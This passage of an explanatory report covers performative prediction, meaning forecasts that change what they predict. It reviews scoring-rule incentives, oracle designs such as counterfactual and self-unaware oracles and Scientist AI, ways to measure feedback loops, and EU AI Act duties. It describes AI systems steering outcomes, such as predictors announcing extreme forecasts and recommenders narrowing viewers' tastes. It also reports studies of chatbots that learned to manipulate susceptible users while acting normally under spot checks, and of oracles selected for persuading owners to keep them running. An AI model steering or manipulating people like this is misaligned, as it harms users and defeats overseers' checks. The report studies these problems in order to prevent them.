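(P − R(P))² + R(P) × (1 − R(P)).

The first part measures how far the forecast is from the true probability. The second measures how uncertain the event is, which is greatest when the probability is 50%.

| Forecast | Probability after the announcement | Error from a wrong forecast | Error from uncertainty | Total |
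|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.0225 | 0.2475 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

Only the forecast of 0.6 matches the probability that results from announcing it, but a predictor that minimises its total error announces 1. That forecast overstates the event's probability by 20 points and makes the event 20 points more likely than the honest forecast of 0.6 would.

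Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, work out how this depends on the strength of the influence. Take an event that would have a probability of 60% if forecasts had no effect. Their formulas give these results, where an influence of 0.2 means that raising the forecast by 10 points raises the probability by 2:

| Influence | Forecast that comes true | Forecast with the lowest error | Probability after the lowest-error forecast |
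|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 63.3% | 60.7% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 80% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 100% | 80% |
| −0.2 | 56.7% | 55.7% | 56.9% |

With an influence of 0.5 or more, the best forecast is always extreme, on whichever side of 50% the event already leaned. The last row shows a self-defeating forecast, like a traffic report that sends drivers elsewhere. A forecaster who ignored the influence would announce 60%, and the probability would fall to 56%. Accounting for the influence in this case reduces both the error and the change in the event, so it does not always increase distortion.

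Squared error is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that an expert who cannot affect the outcome does best by reporting honest beliefs. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper rule can reward a dishonest forecast once the expert has influence, even if the world dampens that influence and only one forecast would come true. Under fairly mild assumptions about how influence varies, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point unless it expresses complete certainty.

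This happens because a small departure from an honest forecast reduces accuracy very little. Moving from 0.6 to 0.7 in the first example puts the forecast 0.05 away from the truth, which adds 0.0025 to the error, but it also reduces the error from uncertainty by 0.0125. The two effects balance only if a small change in the forecast has no effect on uncertainty, which would be a coincidence.

In the newspaper example, an AI that minimised its expected error would be disastrous, because it would announce that a bank run was certain. Honest forecasts of a 10% or 90% chance of a run both have an expected squared error of 0.09. A forecast of 100% makes a run 94.6% likely and has an expected squared error of 0.054, the lowest of any forecast.

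To estimate how large such distortions might be, Oesterheld and colleagues generated random worlds with five possible outcomes. In the 948 they could solve, the best-scoring forecast was an average distance of 0.10 from the probabilities it produced. (In a two-outcome forecast, that distance is an error of about 7 percentage points.) Because the worlds were random, this does not show how far off real forecasts would be. They also looked for scoring rules that would make the distortion arbitrarily small. Such rules exist for two outcomes, but the stakes have to vary enormously between one probability and another. No proper scoring rule can do this for three or more outcomes.

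### When influence does not pay

A forecaster who influences the outcome gains from dishonesty only if the forecast changes how predictable the outcome is. *Forecasting with Feedback* (Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu, 2023) shows this for a human forecaster whose forecast a policymaker reacts to. The outcome is a number, such as inflation, with random variation that the forecast does not affect. The best forecast is unbiased if the forecaster knows exactly how the policymaker will react. When the reaction is uncertain, a larger forecast makes the outcome more volatile, so the forecaster does better by understating the forecast.

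Suppose inflation will be 4 points above target unless the central bank acts. The bank is equally likely to ignore the forecast or to cut inflation by twice the forecast amount. If the forecast is 2 points above target, inflation will be 4 or 0 points above target, so the forecast is right on average and its expected squared error is 4. If the forecast is 1.6, inflation will be 4 or 0.8 points above target, so the forecast is 0.8 points too low on average, but its expected squared error is only 3.2.

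Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu think this might help explain the US Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts, which staff prepare for the officials who set interest rates. The year-ahead forecasts were biased for long periods, and the direction of the bias changed more than once. Measured over ten-year windows, actual inflation rose about one for one with the forecast in the late 1980s, but by the mid-2000s it tended to be lower when the forecast was higher. Economists have usually taken such patterns as signs that forecasters are irrational or fear one kind of error more than another. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu do not claim that feedback is the only cause.

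Biased forecasts are therefore weak evidence that a forecaster wants to change the outcome. The forecaster in this model and the newspaper's AI both aim only to be accurate, but the bank run still harms depositors.

### Which training methods reward influence

A predictor that could reduce its error by steering will not necessarily learn to do so. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Rubi and Johannes consider an *oracle*, an AI system that only answers questions, trained on historical data that its answers did not affect. A model that predicts how the world would develop without its answer and a model that accounts for its answer's effect both fit this data perfectly. The two behave differently only after deployment, so developers cannot tell from training performance which one they have.

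Rubi and Johannes think it plausible that many such oracles will be *myopic*, meaning that they try to make each prediction accurate without considering its effect on later ones. They do not think developers can count on this or know how to make it more likely. A myopic predictor could still steer the event it is predicting, as the forecast of 1 did in the first example.

When developers train on data that the predictor has influenced, the training method matters more. If they repeatedly refit the forecast in the first example to the latest outcomes, it settles at 0.6. Each step adjusts the forecast to outcomes that have already happened, so training doesn't reward the predictor for changing them. If developers instead try many forecasts, wait for the results and keep the one with the smallest error, they end up with a forecast of 1. They may do this unintentionally, for example by running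 several models in different cities and keeping the most accurate one.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that several other methods lead to forecasts that come true or nearly do. One is a prediction market in which each trader has little effect on the price. People in such a market bet on an event, and the price serves as the forecast. Perdomo reaches a similar conclusion about his own method, which finds stable predictors rather than optimal ones. None of these methods ensures a good outcome, because refitting can still lead the newspaper to an honest forecast of 90%.

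Rewarding a predictor for results over a longer period can give it a new incentive to steer people. Tsoy and colleagues consider developers who update forecasts so quickly that they score each one before people have reacted to it. Suppose an event has a probability of 60% and the influence is 0.5. A predictor scored only on its current forecast does best by announcing 60%. If the error on its next forecast also counts, with 90% as much weight, its best first forecast is 65.8%. This raises the event's probability to 62.9% by the next round, making the event slightly easier to predict.

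### Experiments on learned steering

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tested for this kind of hidden incentive in 2020. They gave learning systems a simple game in which one action earned more now but reduced the reward at the next step. The systems were meant to maximize only the immediate reward, so any that gave it up had learned to influence their later rewards. The researchers then added an outer layer of training that compared several learners over a longer period and replaced the worst with copies of the best. With this layer, some learners began to give up immediate reward. The inner training rule had not changed, but the outer layer favored whatever raised total reward over the longer period, including influence on later rewards. Some learners without an outer layer also failed the test, so leaving it out does not fully prevent the problem.

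Recommendation systems can have the same incentive when developers train them to maximise long-term engagement. Suppose a viewer with varied tastes watches 60% of the videos a platform suggests. If the recommender used its first ten suggestions to narrow those tastes, the viewer might watch only 40% of them but 90% of all later suggestions. Steering would then reduce the number of videos watched over the first ten suggestions from 6 to 4, but increase the number watched over 100 suggestions from 60 to 85.

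Carroll and colleagues studied such systems in 2022 using simulated users whose preferences changed in response to what they saw. Recommenders that learned to maximise engagement over a long period shifted those preferences in ways that made users easier to satisfy. The researchers wrote the rules by which preferences changed, so the experiment shows that a recommender can learn to exploit such rules, but not how easily real people's preferences shift. The field experiment on celebrity videos described earlier involved real users but did not test whether the recommender had learned to change them.

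Language models can learn to target particular people. In 2024, Williams and colleagues trained chatbots to maximise approval from simulated users, some of whom rewarded manipulative or deceptive replies. The models reliably learned to give such replies. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise them from the conversation and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else. A developer who checked 100 random conversations would expect only two to involve susceptible users, and would have about a 13% chance of seeing none.

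These chatbots learned to manipulate without forecasting anything or needing an explicit model of their influence. Training reinforced whatever behavior won approval, which for some users included manipulation. Other language models played the users, and the researchers chose which ones would be susceptible, so it is still unclear how often ordinary feedback from real people rewards manipulation.

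### When is influence wrong?

People's preferences change with age, company and experience, so a change is not in itself a sign of wrongdoing. A recommender also cannot avoid having an effect, because it has to show something, and whatever it shows may shape what people like.

Carroll and colleagues suggest one possible standard, which treats a shift in users' preferences as safe if it resembles how those preferences would have changed without the system. This gives developers something to estimate, but it accepts any change that would have happened anyway, and a teenager might have drifted into gambling without any help. It also overlooks good influence, such as that of a teacher who changes pupils' tastes in ways that would not have happened otherwise.

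Leaving events alone can also conflict with honesty when a forecaster has to announce something. This happens with the self-defeating forecast if its influence is −0.2 and the event would have a probability of 60% if forecasts had no effect. By Tsoy and colleagues' formula, the forecaster would have to announce 40% to keep the probability at 60%. The only honest forecast is 56.7%, which lowers the probability by 3.3 points.

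Asking people whether they approve of the change does not settle the matter either. If developers ask afterwards, the steering may have produced the approval, since someone whose tastes have narrowed may be content with them. If developers ask beforehand, people may reject changes they would later be glad of, such as learning to enjoy difficult music.

A more useful standard is based on why the system chose the output and whether the person could have known and objected. A school that predicts dropouts to prevent them is steering its students, but it does so to help them and can tell them about it. A recommender that narrows a viewer's tastes because narrow tastes are easier to satisfy would do so whether or not the viewer benefited, and the viewer has no easy way to find out.

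## Can a system be kept from using its influence?

Developers can train a predictor so that steering people earns it nothing, at least in theory and in small experiments. They cannot remove its influence while people act on its output. Three properties are easy to confuse here:

- A system may not know about its influence.
- A system may know about its influence but gain no reward by using it.
- A system may have no influence, because nobody acts on its output or because the outcome does not depend on what people do.

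Forecasts of bank runs, prices and deaths affect what they predict, and people usually want them so that they can react. Researchers have therefore tried to keep the system from modeling its influence, or to remove the reward for using it.

### Keeping the system ignorant

In 2019 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, proposed a *self-unaware oracle*. Developers would train it to fill in missing parts of text and video from the internet, which would give it a detailed model of the world. That model could include computers, AI systems and a description of the oracle, but it would label nothing as "me" or "my action". Byrnes argued that a system can choose outputs for their effects only if it represents both its own output and what that output leads to. If the oracle did not represent its own output, it might still produce a manipulative answer by chance, but it could not search for one.

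To find a cure for Alzheimer's disease, users would search this oracle's model for the most likely course of events in which somebody cures it within ten years, and then try that cure themselves. They could not give the oracle instructions, because it would not represent itself as having users. Byrnes would add the condition that the discoverers have no access to an AI oracle, so that the answer does not depend on what an oracle would output. He accepted that developers would have to give up reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for the results of its actions, and that a person would have to carry out every plan. The oracle would also make the same errors as other agents that do not model their own influence whenever people's reactions to its forecasts changed the outcome.

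One critic agreed that such an oracle would probably be safe but thought that nobody knew how to build one. A model often predicts the world better if it represents its own effects, so training might produce that representation even if nobody intended it. Byrnes first counted every deterministic program as self-unaware, but he withdrew the example because a game-playing agent that clearly represents its own moves can also be a deterministic program.

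Removing every clue from the training data would be difficult too. Another critic had worked for an advertising company that stripped personal details from its records well enough to meet the European legal standard. The company later found it could still narrow a customer's identity to about three people. Rubi and Johannes point out that a model might infer its own existence from the simple fact that machines can make predictions. Byrnes hoped to avoid relying on clean data by writing the code so that information about the running program stayed separate from the world model, but he had no worked-out design for this.

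Keeping a system ignorant of its own influence also does not protect against selection. Suppose many companies run self-unaware oracles, and a few happen to give answers that persuade their owners to keep them running. After some years, most of the surviving oracles will give such answers, although none of them represents itself. Byrnes compared this to engineers copying the camera features they like, which nobody considers dangerous. The comparison is weaker for a system whose answers can affect its owners' decisions.

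### Self-confirming forecasts without self-awareness

A predictor can also reach a self-fulfilling forecast just by making its account of the future consistent. Suppose the newspaper from the bank-run example uses a self-unaware oracle. The oracle does not recognise the newspaper's forecaster as itself, but it has learned that this forecaster is nearly always right. It makes predictions by drafting a story about the future and revising the parts that do not fit:

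1. In the first draft, the newspaper publishes a 70% chance of a run.
2. Depositors react, and the chance becomes 71.8%.
3. A forecaster that is nearly always right would have published 71.8%, so the oracle changes that part of the story.
4. Depositors in the story now react to the new figure, so the oracle revises it again.

The revisions stop at 90%, the same fixed point the newspaper would reach by repeatedly updating its own forecast, starting from 70%. The oracle outputs 90%, the newspaper prints it, and the forecast comes true.

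This process needs only a belief that some reliable forecaster exists and a method that revises for consistency. It might not always reach a fixed point, because a change that makes one part of the story more plausible can make another part less so. But self-confirming stories are among the most plausible, so a good search will tend to find them. Answers can also move step by step to a fixed point if operators keep asking the same question and the system learns each time what it answered before.

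One suggested remedy is to ask a predictor what would happen if everyone ignored its forecast and those of all similar systems. This requires the predictor to answer the hypothetical question accurately, which ordinary training does not guarantee.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

In 2017, Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a way to train such a predictor, which they called a *counterfactual oracle*. For each question, the oracle produces an answer, and a random draw decides whether anyone sees it. People read most of the answers, and the developers do not train on those. In a small share of cases, the answer stays hidden until the event is over, and the developers then score it and update the oracle.

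Since only hidden answers are scored, the oracle does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads its answer. It may have a full model of its influence, but a hidden answer cannot change the event, so trying to steer the event earns no reward. When people do read an answer, they get a prediction of what would have happened without it.

This training is slow. If developers hide one answer in 100, they need 100,000 questions to get 1,000 training examples, and they must wait for each event to finish. Users also lose the hidden answers, which tempts them to ask again in different words. If they act on the second answer, they change the event developers use to score the hidden one.

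Other systems can defeat the method in the same way. Rubi and Johannes imagine two companies whose counterfactual oracles both forecast semiconductor prices. A simpler example is two newspapers whose oracles forecast bank runs, where a 90% forecast in either paper is enough to make a run 90% likely. If both oracles answer 90% and one answer stays hidden, depositors still read the other, so a run is still 90% likely. Each oracle therefore gets its best score by answering 90%, although neither gains anything from its own influence.

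Developers could instead ask about a world without the oracle, but people in that world would have a reason to build another one. Asking about a world in which nobody can build oracles would avoid this problem, but that world would differ so much from the real one that the answers might be of little use, and developers would have no events to score them against. Rubi and Johannes suggest a compromise in which the oracle predicts what would happen if people saw the output of a simple, fixed model instead of its own. This keeps the question close to the real world without requiring the oracle to find a fixed point.

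### Leaving one route out of the reward

A recommendation system has to show people its output. For such cases, Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt proposed *path-specific objectives* in 2022. These objectives exclude any reward that a system gains through a causal path its developers have ruled out.

For a video platform, the causal diagram has one arrow from the suggestions to how much the viewer watches. A second arrow runs from the suggestions to the viewer's later tastes, and a third from those tastes to later viewing. Suggestions can therefore increase viewing directly or by changing tastes. Ordinary training rewards both routes:

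reward = viewing(suggestions under π, tastes under π).

Here π is the recommender's policy. If developers want to rule out the route through tastes, they choose a harmless baseline policy π₀ and calculate

reward = viewing(suggestions under π, tastes under π₀).

In the earlier example of learned steering, a recommender narrowed a viewer's tastes, which raised the number of videos watched from 60 in 100 to 85. Suppose the viewer's tastes would have stayed varied under the baseline policy, and that a viewer with varied tastes watches 40 in 100 of the narrow suggestions. The path-specific reward for the narrow suggestions is then 40, compared with 60 for ordinary ones, so narrowing the viewer's tastes no longer increases the reward.

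To calculate this reward, developers must estimate how tastes would have developed under a policy they did not use. They must also know every important route by which suggestions have an influence. If the diagram omits the effect of suggestions on the tastes of the viewer's friends, for example, the recommender can still gain by changing those tastes. Even with a correct diagram, the suggestions continue to affect the viewer's real tastes. The method therefore suits things that deliberate steering would harm but ordinary suggestions are unlikely to.

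### Making predictors compete

People can also ask for a separate forecast for each action they might take. A forecast usually affects an outcome by changing what people do. A forecast that already assumes a particular action cannot affect the outcome in that way, though it can still affect which action people choose.

Suppose treatment A works for 50% of patients and treatment B for 25%. A doctor asks a predictor about both and picks the one with the higher predicted success rate. The predictor's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. If the predictor reports both rates truthfully, the doctor chooses A, and the expected score is −0.69. If it reports 20% for A and the true 25% for B, the doctor chooses B, and the expected score rises to −0.56 because B's results are easier to predict. Othman and Sandholm, who devised an example with these probabilities,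 proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike solves this problem for a single predictor.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) shows that competition between two or more predictors can solve this problem. Each predictor's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, so the scores add up to zero. If one predictor steers the doctor towards B, the outcome becomes easier for the others to predict too, so the steering doesn't raise its score.

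For each treatment, the doctor relies on the more favourable of the two forecasts. If one predictor gives A 20% and the other gives it 50%, the doctor still chooses A, and the expected scores are −0.22 for the first predictor and +0.22 for the second. If both give A 20%, the doctor chooses B and both score 0, but either predictor could gain 0.22 by switching to an honest forecast for A. Overstating B would not help a predictor, because the doctor would then choose B and the more accurate predictor would have the higher expected score.

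Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the action they would prefer if they knew the true probabilities. Among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this zero-sum form can achieve that, so such incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident. The main proofs assume that all predictors know the true probabilities. The basic method also gives no strict reward for accuracy about actions the decision-maker does not take.

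The list of actions also has to be detailed. A diner who asks only which restaurant to visit leaves the predictor free to influence the choice of dish. The decision-maker can search a long list quickly by repeatedly splitting it in half, so ten comparisons are enough for 1,000 actions.

Hudson tested the method in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training deliberately rewarded influence by taking into account how each forecast would change a simulated decision-maker's choice. Without competition, models became more accurate about the chosen action, but their accuracy across all actions rose early and then fell sharply, at which point the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With competition, accuracy across all actions and the decision-maker's results kept improving.

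In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer. Competition between two slightly different predictions from the same model removed this behaviour faster and more fully than ending the reward for influence. Competition between identical predictions did about as well as ending the reward. Nobody has yet shown that these results carry over to large models or real decisions.

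### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, 2025) proposed Scientist AI, a system that would explain data and estimate probabilities, with no lasting goals and no awareness of its own situation. The later design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) no longer depends on that lack of awareness. Its predictor is meant to forecast the effects of its own published answers but have no stake in them. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the research organisation where Bengio works, illustrates the danger of a predictor acting to make its predictions come true with the example of a World Cup player who predicts that his team will lose and then throws the game.

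The main safeguard is *consequence-invariant training*. Developers train the predictor on a fixed set of data and never reward or select a version because of what its answers cause. They also cannot select a version for having the smallest error after release, since that would reward steering events toward its predictions. They are allowed to add later observations to the training data for a future version, so the predictor's influence can still reach its successors.

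A predictor could steer outcomes even if its forecasts were all accurate. In one of the paper's examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast sets the chance that it moves up, within a range of 25% to 75%, so any forecast in that range is accurate. The predictor could drive the number to 10 by forecasting 75% whenever the number is below 10 and 25% whenever it is above.

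A consequence-invariant predictor must treat mirror-image futures alike. If it forecasts a 75% chance of moving up from −5, it must forecast a 25% chance of moving up from +5. It therefore cannot drive the number to 10 from both places, but the paper acknowledges that it could still drive it to 0. The paper requires this symmetry only of the training process, because ordinary errors would break it in individual predictors along the way.

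A separate program, the *scaffold*, decides what to publish. It looks for a forecast q that the predictor would still give if q were public:

q = Q(event | do(publish q)),

where Q is the predictor's estimate. In the bank-run example, 10%, 60% and 90% all qualify. The scaffold chooses among them by written rules that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with the least predicted harm, which here is 10%. The whole system still steers depositors, but under a rule that people chose and can check. A *guardrail* also withholds any answer that would raise the predicted risk of a specified harm too far above the risk of giving no answer.

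Bengio and colleagues also give a bound on the chance that training produces a predictor that is dangerous despite the guardrail:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training error, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The paper argues that both are small, because serious harm would require many coordinated errors and training does not reward them. In its example, a harm requires 10,000 separate misjudgements, each with a 1% chance. If these were independent, the chance of all of them would be 10^(−20,000).

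The paper does not assume independence, and one mistaken belief about a type of harm could cause thousands of matching misjudgements. Neither C nor R can be calculated directly. The argument also does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or several predictors that affect one another, a case in which counterfactual oracles fail. The case is still theoretical because the paper lists requirements for preparing the training data but gives no finished method. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining such a predictor with other, partly independent controls.

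### Harm without an incentive to steer

One of Hudson's examples shows why removing the incentive is not enough. An intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. Among one type of patient, 90% die without extra care and 20% die with it. The methods described so far lead to very different results:

| How the hospital gets its forecast | Predicted risk of death | Extra care | Deaths per 100 |
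|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest error after the hospital reacts | 70% | No | 90 |
| Refitting to the latest outcomes | 90%, then 20%, repeatedly | Every other round | 20, then 90 |
| Closest match to the resulting risk | 70% | No | 90 |
| Counterfactual oracle, when the hospital reads it | 90% | Yes | 20 |
| One predictor, one forecast per option | 90% without care, above 90% with it | No | 90 |
| Competing predictors, one forecast per option | 90% without care, 20% with it | Yes | 20 |

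Refitting a model does not reward it for influencing outcomes, but it still leads to 70 deaths per 100 patients in every other round. After a round in which extra care saves most patients, the refitted model rates the next patients as low-risk, so the hospital withholds the care that saved the previous ones.

Bengio and colleagues allow the third method when no forecast would come true. A forecast of 70% would be 20 points off the resulting risk, while any higher forecast would be off by more than 50. The guardrail would not block the 70% forecast, because patients with no forecast would not get extra care either. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guardrail assumes it is safe to give no answer. Their rules would also let the scaffold consider predicted deaths. It could then publish a forecast just above 70%, which would be less accurate but would save 70 more patients per 100.

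The counterfactual oracle's forecast is a useful warning here, although it is 70 percentage points too high once the hospital acts on it. But to train the oracle, the hospital would have to hide some forecasts from doctors, and 90% of the patients whose forecasts were hidden would die unless doctors gave them extra care for another reason.

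## How can developers and regulators measure and limit these loops?

Developers can measure a system's influence by varying its predictions at random, or by finding variation in its records that serves the same purpose. Accuracy tests cannot reveal this influence. The EU's rule on feedback loops in high-risk AI systems does not apply until December 2027 and does not specify how to measure a loop.

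### Why test data cannot reveal influence

Developers usually test a model on records they kept out of its training data. If both sets of records come from the same deployment, the deployed system has influenced both in the same way, so comparing them doesn't reveal its influence.

Suppose a bank scores applicants by their debts, x, on a scale from 0 to 1. An applicant's chance of default is 0.4x + 0.5ŷ, where ŷ is the bank's own prediction, which affects default through the interest rate. The current model predicts ŷ = 0.8x. The default rate is then 0.4x + 0.4x = 0.8x, so the model is exactly right. Take an applicant with x = 0.5, whose predicted risk is 40%. Three explanations fit the bank's records perfectly, but they disagree about what would happen if a new model predicted 20% for this applicant:

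| Explanation of the default rate | Default rate if the prediction falls to 20% |
|---|---|
| The prediction has no influence: 0.8x | 40% |
| The prediction has some influence: 0.4x + 0.5ŷ (the truth) | 30% |
| The prediction determines everything: ŷ | 20% |

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) prove in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* that this problem is general. If applicants with the same features always get the same prediction, developers cannot use the records to separate the effect of the features from the effect of the prediction, unless they know something more about how each affects the outcome.

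Giving a second model the old predictions as an extra input can even make its forecasts less accurate. In the researchers' simulation, the second model attributed the outcomes entirely to the predictions, as in the last row of the table. It then forecast the results of a new deployment less accurately than a model that did not use the predictions.

### Three conditions that make influence measurable

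Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three situations in which developers can estimate from their records how predictions affect outcomes. All three require developers to store each prediction alongside the person's features and outcome, and few public data sets include all of this information.

The most reliable method is to vary the predictions randomly. Suppose the bank randomly adds or subtracts 5 points from its predictions for applicants with x = 0.5. Those with a prediction of 45% default 42.5% of the time, and those with 35% default 37.5% of the time. A 10-point difference in the prediction changes the default rate by 5 points, so the influence is 0.5. Unlike the earlier calculation from two retraining steps, this comparison does not assume that nothing else changed between deployments. Some systems already add random noise to their outputs to protect privacy, and that noise provides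 the variation. But noise of 5 points reveals the effect only near the current predictions. To learn what a 20% prediction would do, the bank must either give one to some similar applicants or assume that the effect stays the same.

Influence is also measurable if the deployed model is *overparameterised*, which here means more complicated than the direct relationship between features and outcomes. Suppose the bank's model had instead predicted 0.4x + 0.4x². The default rate would then be 0.6x + 0.2x². If the direct effect of debts on default is linear, the x² term in the default rate must come from the prediction, and 0.2/0.4 again gives an influence of 0.5. However, the bank cannot confirm from its records that the direct effect is linear. If debts also contributed 0.1x² directly, the same calculation would give 0.75, even though the true influence is still 0.5.

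Finally, some systems give only a few distinct outputs, such as "high risk" and "low risk", so developers can measure the effect of an output by comparing people just above and just below the cutoff. In the earlier example, a school gave extra help to students whose forecast risk of dropping out was above 50%. Students on either side of that line are nearly identical, so if 20% of those just above it and 60% of those just below it drop out, the help explains the difference. We learn little from this about students at 10% or 90% unless help has the same effect on everyone.

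Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested these conditions on US census records to which they added simulated reactions. With 200,000 records, even slight noise in the predictions was enough. With 5,000, errors grew as the new model's predictions moved further from the old model's, so the researchers advise developers to change models gradually. But even a small change can provoke a large reaction. In the statistics blog post *Formalizing questions about feedback loops from model predictions*, Jessica notes that people who oversee a model may stop trusting it if an update conflicts with their expectations, even when the update is more accurate.

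The method also assumes that one person's prediction does not affect anyone else. This assumption fails in the two-road example. If the navigation service sent one random driver south while the other 999 went north, that driver's trip would take 10.02 minutes instead of 30. But if the service then sent everyone south because of that result, it would recreate the jam. The service would instead have to vary the advice for all its drivers together from day to day.

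### A small randomised holdout

A *holdout* is a group of people whom developers deliberately leave outside a model's influence. Suppose a hospital's model flags 2,000 patients a year, each with a predicted 30% risk of readmission. A nurse calls them after discharge, and only 20% are readmitted. The hospital cannot tell whether the calls worked or the model overestimated the risk. If it retrains the model on these results, the predicted risk falls to 20% and the calls may stop, as the extra care did in the intensive care example.

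Now suppose the hospital chooses 200 of the flagged patients at random and gives them ordinary care without a call:

| Group | Patients | Readmitted |
|---|---|---|
| Called | 1,800 | 360 (20%) |
| Holdout | 200 | 60 (30%) |

The model's risk estimate was correct, and the calls reduced the risk by 10 percentage points. With groups of this size, the 95% confidence interval is about 3 to 17 points. Four years of the same results would narrow it to about 7 to 13 points.

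The holdout causes about 20 extra readmissions a year. *When Predictions Shape Reality* describes this kind of harm as a serious ethical objection in medicine. The objection is weaker if the hospital has only enough nurses to call 1,800 people. Some patients would then go without a call anyway, and choosing them by lottery adds no readmissions unless the hospital could have identified the patients who benefit most from calls.

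### Estimating the response before choosing a model

Once developers have data on how people respond to different predictions, they can use it to choose a better model. Lin and Zrnic (2023), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, study a method with three steps:

1. Deploy a range of models chosen at random and record the results.
2. Assume a general form for people's response, such as a straight line, and fit it to those results.
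3. Calculate which model would have the lowest error if the fitted response were correct.

The last step needs no further deployments. The drawback is that the assumed form may be wrong. In one of their examples, a forecast θ changes the probability of an event along a curve, but the developers fit a straight line. Suppose the true probability is 0.5 + 0.05θ + 0.3θ². With plenty of data from forecasts spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best-fitting line is 0.5 + 0.275θ. The results are:

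| Method | Forecast | Probability afterwards | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain until stable | 0.67 | 67% | 0.22 |
| Fit a straight line, then optimise | 0.81 | 74% | 0.20 |
| Optimise with the true curve | 1 | 85% | 0.15 |

The wrong line still beats retraining, but no amount of extra data would close the gap between 0.20 and 0.15. In the table, a better estimate of people's response also leads to more steering, because the developers minimise only prediction error.

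Lin and Zrnic prove that the method's extra error is at most twice the sum of two parts, one from assuming the wrong form of response and one from limited data. The second part shrinks roughly as 1/√n for n records, so halving it takes four times as much data. They compare this with a method that assumes no particular form of response. For a model with ten parameters, halving that method's guaranteed error bound takes about 2,000 times as much data.

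The guarantee can be too loose to help. If the assumed response is right for 90% of people and the other 10% behave arbitrarily, one version of the bound allows an extra squared error of 0.4, while forecasting 50% every time would produce a squared error of only 0.25. In Lin and Zrnic's simulations, the method did much better than this worst case, quickly reaching an error that reflected how wrong the assumed form was. They have not tested it on a deployed system, and they warn that a crude model of people's responses may misrepresent some demographic groups. The sellers in the earlier pricing example made a similar mistake that hurt their customers when they left rivals' prices out of their demand estimates.

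Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a more cautious method by Xue and Sun. It considers a set of responses close to the estimated one and picks the model with the best worst-case result across the set. Developers still have to decide how wide to make the set. They may also struggle to collect the data, because deploying a new model often costs far more than gathering data from it, according to *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026).

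### Deciding how much intervention a system needs

Few organisations will run experiments on every model they use. *When Predictions Shape Reality* proposes a matrix for deciding which models to focus on. It rates both a system's influence on its data and the consequences of that influence as low, medium or high. A hurricane forecast has low impact on this scale, even if it saves many lives, because it does not change the hurricane.

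| | Low impact | Medium impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low strength** | Earthquake aftershocks | Shop stock forecasts | One-time market exploit |
| **Medium strength** | Personal music recommendations | Online shop recommendations | Bail decisions |
| **High strength** | Computer-game characters | Surge pricing | Credit scoring |

The paper recommends ordinary monitoring for systems with low strength and low or medium impact. It considers automatic retraining or optimisation safe for systems with medium or high strength but low impact. Every high-impact system needs human governance and possibly a redesign. Online shop recommendations and surge pricing fall outside the written rules for these three zones, although the paper suggests a technique for each.

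The paper illustrates the matrix with examples but reports no test of it. It describes placing a system in the matrix as subjective, and nobody has checked whether two assessors would agree or whether using the matrix leads to better decisions. The paper also applies its definition of impact inconsistently. It gives shop stock forecasts a medium impact because inaccurate forecasts waste money, but the definition excludes the cost of errors. Developers could make the strength rating less subjective by measuring strength, for example as performative power or through a holdout.

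The remedy also depends on the kind of loop. Stronger regularisation can stop a retrained prediction from growing without limit, while slower updating or pooled feedback may help with chatbots that learn from their users. None of these remedies would have helped the hospital that withheld radiotherapy from the patients who benefited from it, because its model was already stable.

### What the law requires

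The EU's AI Act is one of the few laws that mention feedback loops by name. Article 15(4), as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must remove or minimize the risk that biased outputs will feed into later inputs, and must address any loops that remain.

The duty applies only to high-risk systems that continue to learn after they are put into use. The high-risk category includes AI used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, but not ordinary video recommendation or general conversation with chatbots. A hospital model that never changes after installation is also outside the duty, even if doctors' reactions to it harm patients. It is unclear from the wording whether the duty covers a model that its developers retrain privately and release as a new version each year.

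The article sets no limit on a loop's strength and gives no method for measuring it, though it calls for the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes machine-learning research on robustness as an effort to limit unwanted changes in a model's outputs. Existing robustness tests may not help much, because a self-fulfilling model can give steady outputs.

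The Article 15(4) duty was due to start in August 2026 for stand-alone high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July moved that date to 2 December 2027. The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL gives a new date of 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. So no regulator can have enforced the duty yet.

The Act also calls for providers to monitor high-risk systems after release, including their interactions with other AI systems where relevant. Its preamble, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, exempts sensitive operational data held by police forces from this monitoring. Outside reviewers checking for a runaway policing loop would need records of where officers went and what they found, and the exemption may cover some of those records.

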